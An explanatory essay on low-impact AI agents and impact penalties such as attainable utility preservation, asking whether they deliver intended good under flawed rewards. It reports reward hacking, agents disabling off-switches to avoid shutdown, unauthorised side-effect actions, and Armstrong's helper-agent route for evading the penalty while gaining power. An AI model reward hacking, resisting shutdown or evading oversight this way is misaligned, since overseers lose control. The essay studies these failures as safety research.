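# Whether low-impact agents still do what their designers intend when the reward is wrong

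## The question and the terms it needs

A low-impact agent is an artificial agent that pursues a task while changing the rest of the world as little as it can. Researchers proposed such agents as a safeguard against badly written goals, because an agent that changes little can do only a little damage if its goal is mistaken. But people build machines in order to change something, so the safeguard also limits how useful the agent can be. The question is whether such an agent still brings about what its designers wanted when the goal they wrote down is wrong.

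Suppose a factory's owners give a robot one point for every widget it makes and no points for anything else. The robot may run the conveyor belt too fast, spill paint and injure a worker, since none of this loses it points and some of it saves time. If the owners add a heavy penalty for changing things, the robot may stand still, since making a widget also changes things. The owners wanted widgets at a decent rate from a factory that still works the next day. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a robotic factory assistant to explain why damage is worse than an ordinary mistake. If the robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and carry on, but correcting the reward doesn't repair broken equipment.

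### Rewards, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect a numerical score. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world and each action the agent could take there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Later reward usually counts for less because designers pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy could collect from that state onwards.

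Suppose γ is 0.9 and an intact factory can make one widget per step forever. Its optimal value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. If the belt jams for three steps, the value drops to 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. If the belt breaks beyond repair, the value is 0. Optimal value measures the most someone could achieve, whatever the agent does, so a robot that stands idle in an intact factory collects nothing but leaves the optimal value at 10.

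The primary reward is the reward function the designers give the agent. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as the designers would on full reflection. Nobody has written it down, and the agent does not have it. For the factory, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) suggests a true reward along the lines of assembling widgets without spilling the paint, breaking the belt, injuring workers, "etc." Most of the difficulty is in specifying what "etc." covers. A primary reward is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the same test. For example, a reward of one point per widget ranks a wrecked factory with 101 widgets above a sound one with 100. The intended good is the benefit the owners wanted, as opposed to a high score on the primary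 reward.

### Side effects and the penalty on them

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early and plain description of the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the list of other things to protect, such as electrical sockets and walls, is open-ended. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximises it may accept major disruption for a tiny advantage in the task.

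A side effect is a change the agent causes that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want and disruption tends to lead away from it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add a reason why designers miss them. The paper splits a reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment generally. Designers can foresee most of what concerns the task, but the environmental part has to cover everything else that might happen.

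An impact penalty replaces the open-ended list with a single quantity that grows with how much the agent changes. Lindner and colleagues give a form that fits most of the proposals:

score = primary reward − λ × (deviation from the baseline)

The baseline is the situation against which we compare the agent's effect. The simplest choice is the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the agent would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. In the factory, it would have a reason to stop the lorries from taking finished goods away. The usual fix is to compare with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, though "nothing" can be hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Deviation also has competing definitions, some of which, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP), measure change in what the agent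 could achieve.

The number λ is the penalty strength. Its reciprocal, k = 1/λ, is the allowance, the amount of impact the agent may trade for one unit of reward. Invented figures for the factory show what λ does:

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless production | 10 | 12 | 8.8 | −2 | −50 |
| Careful production | 8 | 2 | 7.8 | 6 | −2 |
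| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Careful production scores highest when the penalty strength λ is between 0.2 and 4. Below that range the robot wrecks its surroundings, and above it the robot does nothing. These limits depend on the units of the reward. If the owners raise the reward to two points per widget and leave λ alone, they halve the force of the penalty, perhaps without noticing. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designers' belief about how wrong the reward might be. Strong penalties also cause idleness in practice. When Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli raised the penalty strength far enough in SafeLife, a grid-world game with fragile patterns that the agent can destroy, the trained agent stopped moving.

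### Four ways for a reward to be wrong

There is no reason to expect one penalty to help equally with every kind of mistake in a reward, so it is useful to distinguish the kinds. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings and sorted the flaws into wrong weights, wrong concepts and too narrow a scope. A slightly different division works better for the question about low impact, though many of the best examples come from their paper.

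The reward may leave out something that matters. The standard example is a vase that an agent breaks because the reward doesn't count it. In a simulated epidemic, Pan and colleagues had an agent set the severity of social distancing, with a reward that covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. A larger model tightened the rules early, before the public could see much sign of infection. It did well on health and the economy, but its policy would probably have caused public unrest.

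A reward may include everything that matters but give some of it the wrong weight. For example, a city may want short commutes and, to reduce emissions, gentle acceleration, but its reward penalizes acceleration too little. Errors of this kind seem somewhat milder than other reward errors. Of the four wrongly weighted rewards that Pan and colleagues list, one led to a drop in the true reward, compared with four of the five rewards that were wrong in other ways. The sample is small, however, and one of the three apparently harmless weighting errors, in an Atari game, did lower the true reward after enough training.

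The reward may target the wrong thing, usually something that tends to accompany the real goal. In a traffic simulation, the real goal was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Smaller models merged their car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway had no need to slow down, even though the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. Even a very small error of this sort can lead an agent away from the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward function slightly rewards a stepping stone on the way to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a long unrewarded stretch afterwards, so the agent gets the best average reward by staying on the stepping stone.

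Finally, the reward may give a huge score to an absurd outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of some state and action where the reward in use far exceeds the true one. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator ran on, and collected a high score without flying. In the factory, a loose cable on the widget counter might register a million widgets whenever something touches it. At λ = 1, a million points would outweigh the penalty for almost any amount of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, anticipated this problem and proposed capping the goal at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty,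 and leaving the penalty uncapped.

### Little harm and intended good

The claim that a low-impact agent does little harm is different from the claim that it does the good its designers intended, but people who discuss these agents often conflate the two. Armstrong and Levinstein kept them separate. They saw one challenge in defining low impact and another in making sure that the impact is "not too low" for the agent to be useful.

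The line is less sharp in the work on AUP. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues want the agent to preserve the optimal value of the true reward, and they say they can accept a robot that merely paces the factory floor. The idle robot meets that standard because the factory keeps its value of 10. The designers can then correct the reward and collect the value later, which is a real benefit, but one that comes from the correction. The stronger claim is that the agent does the intended good while the reward is still wrong. The paper's experiments are relevant to that claim to some extent, since they record both the damage the agents do and the reward they earn.

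The word "baseline" can obscure the difference. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, researchers on side effects use a baseline as a reference for measuring impact, not as a level of performance for the agent to beat. An agent can match its baseline exactly and still be worthless. To test the stronger claim, one has to check whether the outcome is better, by the true reward, with the agent than without it.

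Evidence from current systems shows the opposite case, in which an agent does useful work and causes harm in the same run. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls this "harmful success". For example, the agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured something similar on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks with 11 frontier language models. The agent took an unauthorised action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object, in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. These figures suggest that task success is poor evidence of harmlessness, though the study did not test impact penalties and so leaves open whether they would help.

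### The argument in four premises

The case for the stronger claim rests on four premises:

1. Acceptable ways of doing the task change little.
2. Disasters change much.
3. Among plans that change little, those that score well on the flawed reward tend to serve the designers' intention.
4. The designers can set the penalty strength so that the agent acts but stops short of disaster.

If all four hold, the designers do not need a correct reward. The penalty rules out the disasters, some acceptable plans remain, and the flawed reward is good enough to pick out a useful one.

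Acceptable plans for the factory plausibly change little in the world, and the same can be true even for very hard tasks. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, cite a thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and do nothing else. The task is far beyond present technology, but the only intended change is that two strawberries end up on a plate.

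Whether a disaster counts as a large change depends on how one measures change. Naiff and Goel describe a case in which an AI's actions push the Earth slightly off balance and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the penalty is based on displaced mass, the penalty for killing every human is trivial by comparison. A workable measure must therefore partly reflect what people care about. Victoria Krakovna, who devised one of the best-known impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure free of human values probably cannot also be useful. Her example, which she credits to Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether anyone cared about what was in the bucket.

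The claim about intended good depends on the third premise, since the others could at most deliver an agent that is active and harmless. The third premise assumes that the flawed reward is evidence of what the designers want. This seems right in the factory, where a robot that may change only a little, and earns points only for widgets, has few ways to earn them other than making widgets. But stopping the car on the ramp scored well and defeated the purpose, even though stopping a car is a modest change by most measures.

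*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the hope that a flawed reward can still be useful. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed reward causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still do better than the status quo when its flawed reward contains only a modest amount of that information. The proof limits the agent by keeping it close to the policies one would choose with no information about the reward. An impact penalty limits the agent differently, so the result does not automatically apply to it.

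The table above shows a fairly wide range of good values for the penalty strength λ, but the owners of a real factory would not have this table, and they could not safely find the range by trying values such as λ = 0.1. They would naturally start with a penalty so strong that the robot does nothing, then weaken it in small steps until the robot does useful work. This is safe only if useful work begins well before the penalty is weak enough to allow a disaster. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with a penalty strength that is adjusted while the agent runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. Such guarantees are much less useful when a single violation could destroy the factory than when each one spills a tin of paint.

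## Penalising change to the world and change to the agent's options

The penalty strength λ multiplies a measure of the agent's impact. Naiff and Goel assign low-impact agency to the "do nothing else" part of the strawberry task's instructions, which they find hard to formalise. Researchers have tried several measures. Some compare the world with how it would be without the agent, and others count the situations that the agent can no longer bring about. AUP measures how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own.

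### Features of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which an AI runs with the world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. To make the comparison meaningful, they send the "on" signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. They then describe each possible future by a very long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Futures with the same values on every item count as the same future. If w is one such set of values, then

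impact = the largest value, over all w, of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

Suppose the list separates only three kinds of future, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the AI is off. A modest plan might change these to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.2, for an impact of 0.01. A plan to seize the region's power supply might change them to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, for an impact of 0.7. The quantities on the list, such as the rotation of Io, don't need to matter to anyone for this to work. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without changing some of the billions of varied quantities being tracked.

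Measuring impact with probabilities helps separate deliberate effects from accidents. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and as a result swings a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly change. Lindner and colleagues favour probabilities for much the same reason. In a chaotic environment, a single history in which the agent acts soon looks quite different from one in which it doesn't. A penalty on that difference is large for every action, so the agent does nothing.

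The formula above can miss an AI that changes everything but leaves many outcomes possible. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures with the AI off, and 1,000 completely different but equally likely futures with it on. No future's probability differs by more than 0.001 between the two cases. The formula does catch an AI that forces the world into a few outcomes, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein expect of a powerful one. Adding up the differences would catch the first kind of AI too, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work.

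A harder problem is that such a measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller can choose among several reactions to make the product, and may choose one that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste that is harmless. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value makes the controller shut the plant and a lower one still favours the lighter, toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so without using any resources.

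Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a measure that comes closer to what people care about. It measures how much the AI's presence changes the expected success of each goal in a large, varied set. If the set roughly covers what humans value, an AI that barely affects any of those goals has low impact in the sense we want. Later measures also use many goals or outcomes at once, but they measure what remains possible instead of what will happen.

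### Reachable states

Many of the changes that people worry about are ones that nobody can undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of one state from another on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. Otherwise it is 1, or somewhat less if the designers choose to discount for the number of steps the journey takes. The obvious penalty is then

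unreachability = 1 − reachability of the baseline from the current state

This formula gives the maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more at no extra charge. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent might want to reach, and not only at the baseline:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

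Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change. It has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, and the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, and the penalty is 0.75. The plain unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

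The improvement is smaller than it looks. However many vases are in the room, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for a hundred. Most people would consider breaking a hundred vases more than twice as bad as breaking one. The penalty behaves this way because the measure counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This would make the measure depend on human values again, although the designers would not have to list every side effect.

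The formula takes the maximum with 0 separately for each state, so a new option can't compensate for a lost one. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that destroys one option and creates another may have as much empowerment as before, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply.

The penalty still allows some irreversible actions, as it should. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette if the reward is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. It won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds, because the time saved is worth less than the penalty.

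Relative reachability also counts a state as easy to reach if it is one step away, even if that step would bring a large negative reward. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is impractical outside very small simulated worlds.

### How well the agent could pursue other goals

AUP measures impact in terms of goals instead of states. Turner set out an early version in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which starts from the idea that a bad impact on people is a fall in their ability to achieve their goals. More generally, impact is any change in that ability. What humanity could achieve is very hard to calculate, so AUP uses what the agent could achieve as a stand-in. Making one paperclip leaves nearly every other project possible, unlike turning the planet into paperclips.

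The designers choose some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal, let Q(a) be the most the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues define

penalty(a) = the sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

scale = the sum over auxiliary goals of Q(nothing)

AUP reward = primary reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

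Dividing the penalty by the scale keeps the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result. If someone doubled every auxiliary reward, the penalty and the scale would both double and the ratio would stay the same. The 2018 version instead divides by the impact of making one paperclip, which gives designers a more tangible unit.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. The second depends heavily on a vase and the third depends on it a little. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the figures are as follows:

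| Action | Value of the three goals | Total change | Change / 24 | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10, 3, 5 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Take a careful step | 9.8, 7.9, 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.01 |

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering a box by the short route, through the vase, and 0.95 for the slightly slower route around it. After the penalties are deducted, the short route scores 0.83 and the careful route 0.94, so the robot goes around the vase. A third plan is to carry the box carefully in a circle. The penalty is again about 0.01, but this plan earns no reward, so it scores −0.01. Because the careful delivery and the circle have nearly the same penalty, the robot's choice between them depends on the primary reward. The designers' wishes, or their mistakes, therefore still affect what a low-impact agent does.

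The reward can also outweigh the penalty. If the route through the vase earned at least 0.16 more than the careful route, the robot would break the vase. Small penalties add up too. Fifteen careful steps change the auxiliary goals by as much as one broken vase, so a robot facing a long enough detour would do better to go straight through. Similarly, Turner's 2018 analysis shows that dividing the same behaviour into finer actions and penalising each one cannot lower the total penalty.

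The penalty for destruction also has an upper limit. An action that reduced all three goals to zero would cause a change of 24, which equals the scale, so the deduction would be 0.67. If the faulty reward offered a full point for that action, the agent would choose it over doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues argue that penalising changes in an agent's ability to achieve arbitrary goals can protect what the designers care about, because abilities tend to rise and fall together. Broken factory equipment is bad for almost any goal that involves making something, so a penalty based on a few such goals will probably keep the equipment usable for the true reward, even though that reward is not among them. The team's later version uses a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. *Towards a New Impact Measure* similarly proves that an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without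 changing its ability to achieve at least one other. However, the theorem covers every goal a computer could evaluate, while a real agent would use a small selection, and the proof does not guarantee that this selection includes the affected goal.

Relative reachability is a special case of AUP under certain conditions. Krakovna and colleagues write both as a weighted sum of changes in value. Relative reachability uses the goal of reaching each state and counts only decreases in value, while AUP allows any goals and counts both increases and decreases.

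*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that AUP tracks the agent's own ability to pursue other goals, which can differ from everyone else's. A robot that locks a storeroom and keeps the key can still get in, but it has shut the workers out. *Be Considerate* discusses an alternative that rewards an agent for preserving a human's empowerment. Designers could also pick auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this returns them to the original difficulty of writing value functions that are roughly right in every situation.

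### The baseline and the vase on the conveyor belt

All of these measures compare what the agent does with a baseline, and a poor baseline can produce strange behaviour even if the measure is sensible. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to block other people's changes, such as the lorries' collections at the factory. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

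The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the unbroken vase counts as a deviation at every later step, and the agent can remove it by putting the vase back on the belt.

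In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the episode lasts 20 steps and the rescue earns 50 points. If the agent loses 1 point for each step of deviation, it finishes with 32 points if it leaves the vase in safety for 18 steps, and 48 if it returns the vase after two. The task reward gives the agent no reason to leave the vase in safety, because the agent earns it at the moment of rescue, whether or not the vase stays whole afterwards. Researchers call this kind of reversal offsetting, and here it undoes the benefit the designers wanted.

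Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent it. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step, given everything it has already done. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so returning it to the belt counts as a change and is penalised. The agent is penalised only once for the rescue, so it has no continuing penalty to escape.

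Comparing one step at a time can miss or understate delayed effects. Just after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the next baseline. Turner and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent remains switched on. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step adds only 1 unit of penalty before scaling, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the second. The actual difference in value between running forever and shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996.

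The remedy is to look further ahead. The agent imagines taking its action and then doing nothing for some time, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the example of a plan to open a door, cross the room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for the first action, the agent compares opening the door and then waiting with waiting from the start. For the second, it compares opening the door, crossing the room and waiting with opening the door and waiting. With a vase on a belt, the imagined wait is long enough for the vase to fall.

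Forecasting as if the agent will do nothing after its next action can give misleading results. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent about to jump, whose forecast would include the jump but not the landing. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead.

The stepwise baseline also removes a kind of offsetting that designers would welcome. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty. Closing the door may even add to the penalty if changes in both directions count, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the inaction baseline's incentive to return the rescued vase,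 but gives the agent no reason to protect the one in the hall. Lindner and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

Neither baseline works well where doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such an agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody would have to define an equivalent baseline for every task.

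*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. The designers supply a baseline policy, which may be to do nothing or some other default. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible under that policy, so it has no reason to save the sushi from the customer. The proof that this removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic worlds, where each action has a single certain result.

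### Gains in ability

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains. A gain may seem harmless, such as the factory robot becoming better at making widgets, but Turner and colleagues argue for penalising gains because the designers must remain able to correct the agent.

Suppose the robot predicts that the owners will shut it down if it does nothing, so its three auxiliary goals are worth only 1 each. If it hides in the factory, it can keep running, and the goals are worth 10, 8 and 6. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, since every value has gone up. AUP divides the total change of 21 by a scale of 3 and multiplies the result by λ = 0.67, which gives a penalty of about 4.7 points. This is far above the ceiling of 0.67 on losses because the low value of doing nothing makes the scale small.

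AUP also penalises the robot for switching itself off when nobody intended to switch it off, because that would reduce all three goals. Turner and colleagues wanted roughly this combination, an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. It also fits the aim of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents AUP as a way to build agents that have limited impact and do not autonomously seek power.

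Penalising increases as well as decreases in an agent's options gives it less reason to improve anything. Krakovna and colleagues found that penalising both discouraged an agent from disabling its off-switch in a small simulated world, while penalising only decreases did not. They warn, however, that penalising both can also impede desirable change. For example, a robot that repairs a broken machine increases what it could achieve with that machine, and AUP penalises this increase by the same amount whether or not the owners are pleased with the repair.

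### Charging gains in the agent's own goal

A penalty based on auxiliary goals can miss gains in power that don't change the agent's ability to achieve those goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to remain switched on. A very capable agent might get much better at its own task, and so gain considerable power over people, without becoming any more likely to stay on. A later variant of AUP prevents this by using the primary reward as the auxiliary goal, so the agent is penalised whenever it gets better at pursuing that reward.

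In its most developed form, the variant looks only at gains, and only at the future, so the agent can collect reward in the present without charge. If V is the optimal value under the primary reward, then

charge = λ × max(V after the action − V after doing nothing, 0) / (V now − value of doing nothing now)

The value of doing nothing now is the most total reward the agent could collect if it idled for one step and then acted optimally. The agent could usually take the same powerful action one step later, so it loses very little by idling once. Without the division, a large gain in power might therefore produce only a tiny penalty.

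In the factory, γ is 0.9 and one widget per step forever is worth 10. Suppose the robot can spend one step installing a second production line, which doubles output from then on. A factory with two lines is worth 20, and one with a single line is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, because the best plan is to install the second line immediately. Making a widget leaves the robot in a factory worth 18, just as an idle step would, so it incurs no penalty. Installing the line leaves the robot in a factory worth 20, a gain of 2. The divisor is 18 − 0.9 × 18, or 1.8, so the penalty is about 1.1λ. Expanding is worth 8 more than ordinary production, so the robot will stay with one line if λ is above 7.2.

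This is close to what a cautious owner might want, but the variant gives up much of the original purpose. Breaking a vase doesn't help the robot make widgets, so the variant doesn't penalise it and can't prevent ordinary side effects like this one. It also doesn't penalise immediate reward. If touching the loose cable on the widget counter registers a million widgets in the same step, the robot can touch it without penalty.

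The penalty also discourages slow work. If a job is rewarded only on completion, each step towards completion makes the future more valuable than an idle step would. In the factory example, each such step incurs a penalty of about 1.1λ, the same as the step that installs a second production line. A penalty strong enough to prevent the expansion could therefore also prevent the robot from starting any long job that is rewarded only at the end.

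### The helper-agent objection

Stuart Armstrong has raised an objection to most forms of AUP. In the post *Appendix*, he argues that an agent can often build a helper agent without triggering the impact penalty, and that the helper can then gain great power and reshape the world, still without triggering it.

This happens because AUP measures what one particular agent could achieve, and the helper is a separate machine. The penalty would still reflect the helper's abilities if the first agent could make full use of them, but the agent may be able to prevent itself from doing so. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can therefore keep its measured ability low while its real influence grows.

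The stepwise baseline stops an agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also makes the penalty easier to evade with a helper. Once the helper is running, it will carry on whether or not the first agent acts at the next step, so its effects appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. If the first agent does nothing from then on, its penalty is exactly zero. The older inaction baseline works better for measures that describe the world without reference to a particular agent, since there would be no helper if the agent had never acted. Even with that baseline, a helper can still mostly neutralise a penalty on the agent's own gains in ability.

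Armstrong and Levinstein had a related worry about their own proposal. The AI calculates the penalty using its own probability estimates, and it might alter the part of itself that makes them. They were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its successors shared the commitment.

One reply to the objection is that building a helper is itself a large impact. A half-finished powerful machine already increases what its builder could do, so the penalty should apply during construction. This seems right for many ways of building one. But the stepwise penalty counts only what an action adds compared with pausing, and an agent may be able to plan the work so that pausing makes no measurable difference.

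Another reply is that the helper could be quite constrained, because keeping the penalty at zero may require it to offset every change in the first agent's abilities. For example, AUP would normally penalise weakening the first agent. But the helper may need to respect this constraint only at the very beginning, after which the first agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

Supporters of the own-reward variant also reply that the agent would be giving up its own ability to pursue the primary reward, which is the usual motive for seeking power. This is somewhat persuasive if the agent must earn the reward by its own actions. But a reward for widgets normally counts widgets regardless of who makes them, so a restrained agent with an unrestrained helper can still get a very high score.

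AUP's proponents have largely accepted the diagnosis, but they regard the problem as a flaw in how the formulas define inaction, and they point out that design changes removed several earlier flaws. That is some reason for optimism, but this problem has survived those changes, which suggests that it is harder to fix. It hardly matters for a factory robot that can only make widgets. For an agent that can build a capable successor, a low penalty would be poor evidence of low impact, and the successor would pursue the same flawed reward with no penalty.

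## Whether acceptable plans come before disastrous ones as the penalty is relaxed

An agent that builds a helper escapes the impact measure. Even with a sound measure, the designers have to raise the allowance k from a low value without causing a disaster. Whether they can depends on the order in which plans become attractive to the agent as k rises.

### A budget and a trade-off

Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, analysed that order in a blog post under his online name. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, considers an agent that chooses from a finite list of complete plans, each with a reward and an impact, and compares two rules:

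budget rule: pick the plan with the highest reward among those with an impact of at most k

trade-off rule: pick the plan with the highest value of reward − impact / k

The trade-off rule is the penalty described so far, with λ written as 1/k. For a reinforcement learner, "reward" here means the total discounted reward from a course of behaviour, and "impact" means the total discounted penalty.

Suppose the factory robot has four plans. It can do nothing, make widgets carefully, make them so fast that the belt breaks, or strip the town for parts and turn those into widgets.

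| Plan | Reward | Impact | Chosen under the budget rule | Chosen under the trade-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | k below 2 | k below 1/3 |
| Careful production | 6 | 2 | k from 2 to 10 | k from 1/3 to 4 |
| Fast production | 8 | 10 | k from 10 to 100 | k from 4 to 45 |
| Strip the town | 10 | 100 | k from 100 | k above 45 |

The switching points for the budget rule are simply the impacts. Under the trade-off rule, a plan with more reward and more impact overtakes another plan once

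k > extra impact / extra reward

The robot chooses careful production over doing nothing once k passes 2/6, or 1/3. Fast production adds 8 units of impact for 2 more units of reward, so the robot switches to it once k passes 4. Stripping the town adds another 90 units of impact for the last 2 units of reward, so the robot doesn't choose it until k passes 45.

Extra impact and reward are measured against the plan the agent would otherwise carry out, which may not be doing nothing. TurnTrout gives the example of someone who can earn $20 by mowing a lawn for an hour or $45 by delivering newspapers for four hours. The paper route pays $11.25 an hour, but compared with mowing it brings in only $25 more for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour. Someone who values an hour at $10 should therefore mow the lawn and stop. Tending a garden for an hour for $15 is called a dominated plan because it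 never makes sense when mowing pays more for the same time.

TurnTrout proves that the impact added per extra unit of reward always increases as k rises. In the factory, the first 6 units of reward add a third of a unit of impact each, the next 2 add 4 each, and the last 2 add 45 each. The agent makes the low-impact improvements before the high-impact ones, which is what the designers want. Between the point where the agent first produces carefully and the point where it strips the town, k has to grow 135-fold under the trade-off rule, but only 50-fold under the budget rule.

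The budget rule also lets the robot do damage for a very small gain. At k = 10 it breaks the belt for any gain, so it would do so even if fast production scored 6.01 instead of 8. Under the trade-off rule, it would not break the belt for that gain until k reached 800.

### An overvalued disaster

Suppose the flawed reward gives stripping the town 1,000 points instead of the modest score used so far, perhaps because the work jolts the faulty widget counter. Under the trade-off rule, this plan beats doing nothing as soon as k passes 100/1,000, or 0.1. Careful production doesn't beat doing nothing until k passes 1/3, and by then stripping the town is worth 700 points after the penalty. So as the owners raise k, the robot goes straight from doing nothing to stripping the town, without ever choosing careful production.

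The budget rule still excludes the disaster at every k below 100, whatever the disaster's score, and the robot still produces carefully when k is between 2 and 10.

A much smaller error is enough to cause trouble. Once the reward for stripping the town exceeds 30.5, the agent skips fast production as the penalty is relaxed. With a reward of 100, the owners get careful production only when k is between 1/3 and about 1.04. With a reward of 300, no value of k gives them careful production.

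TurnTrout proves a lemma about plans that the agent chooses at some value of k under the trade-off rule. If one such plan comes after another under that rule, it also comes after it under the budget rule. The post concludes from this that if no disaster precedes a plan under the budget rule, none precedes it under the trade-off rule either. Here careful production comes well before stripping the town under the budget rule. But the agent doesn't choose careful production at any k under the trade-off rule, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that it comes first there.

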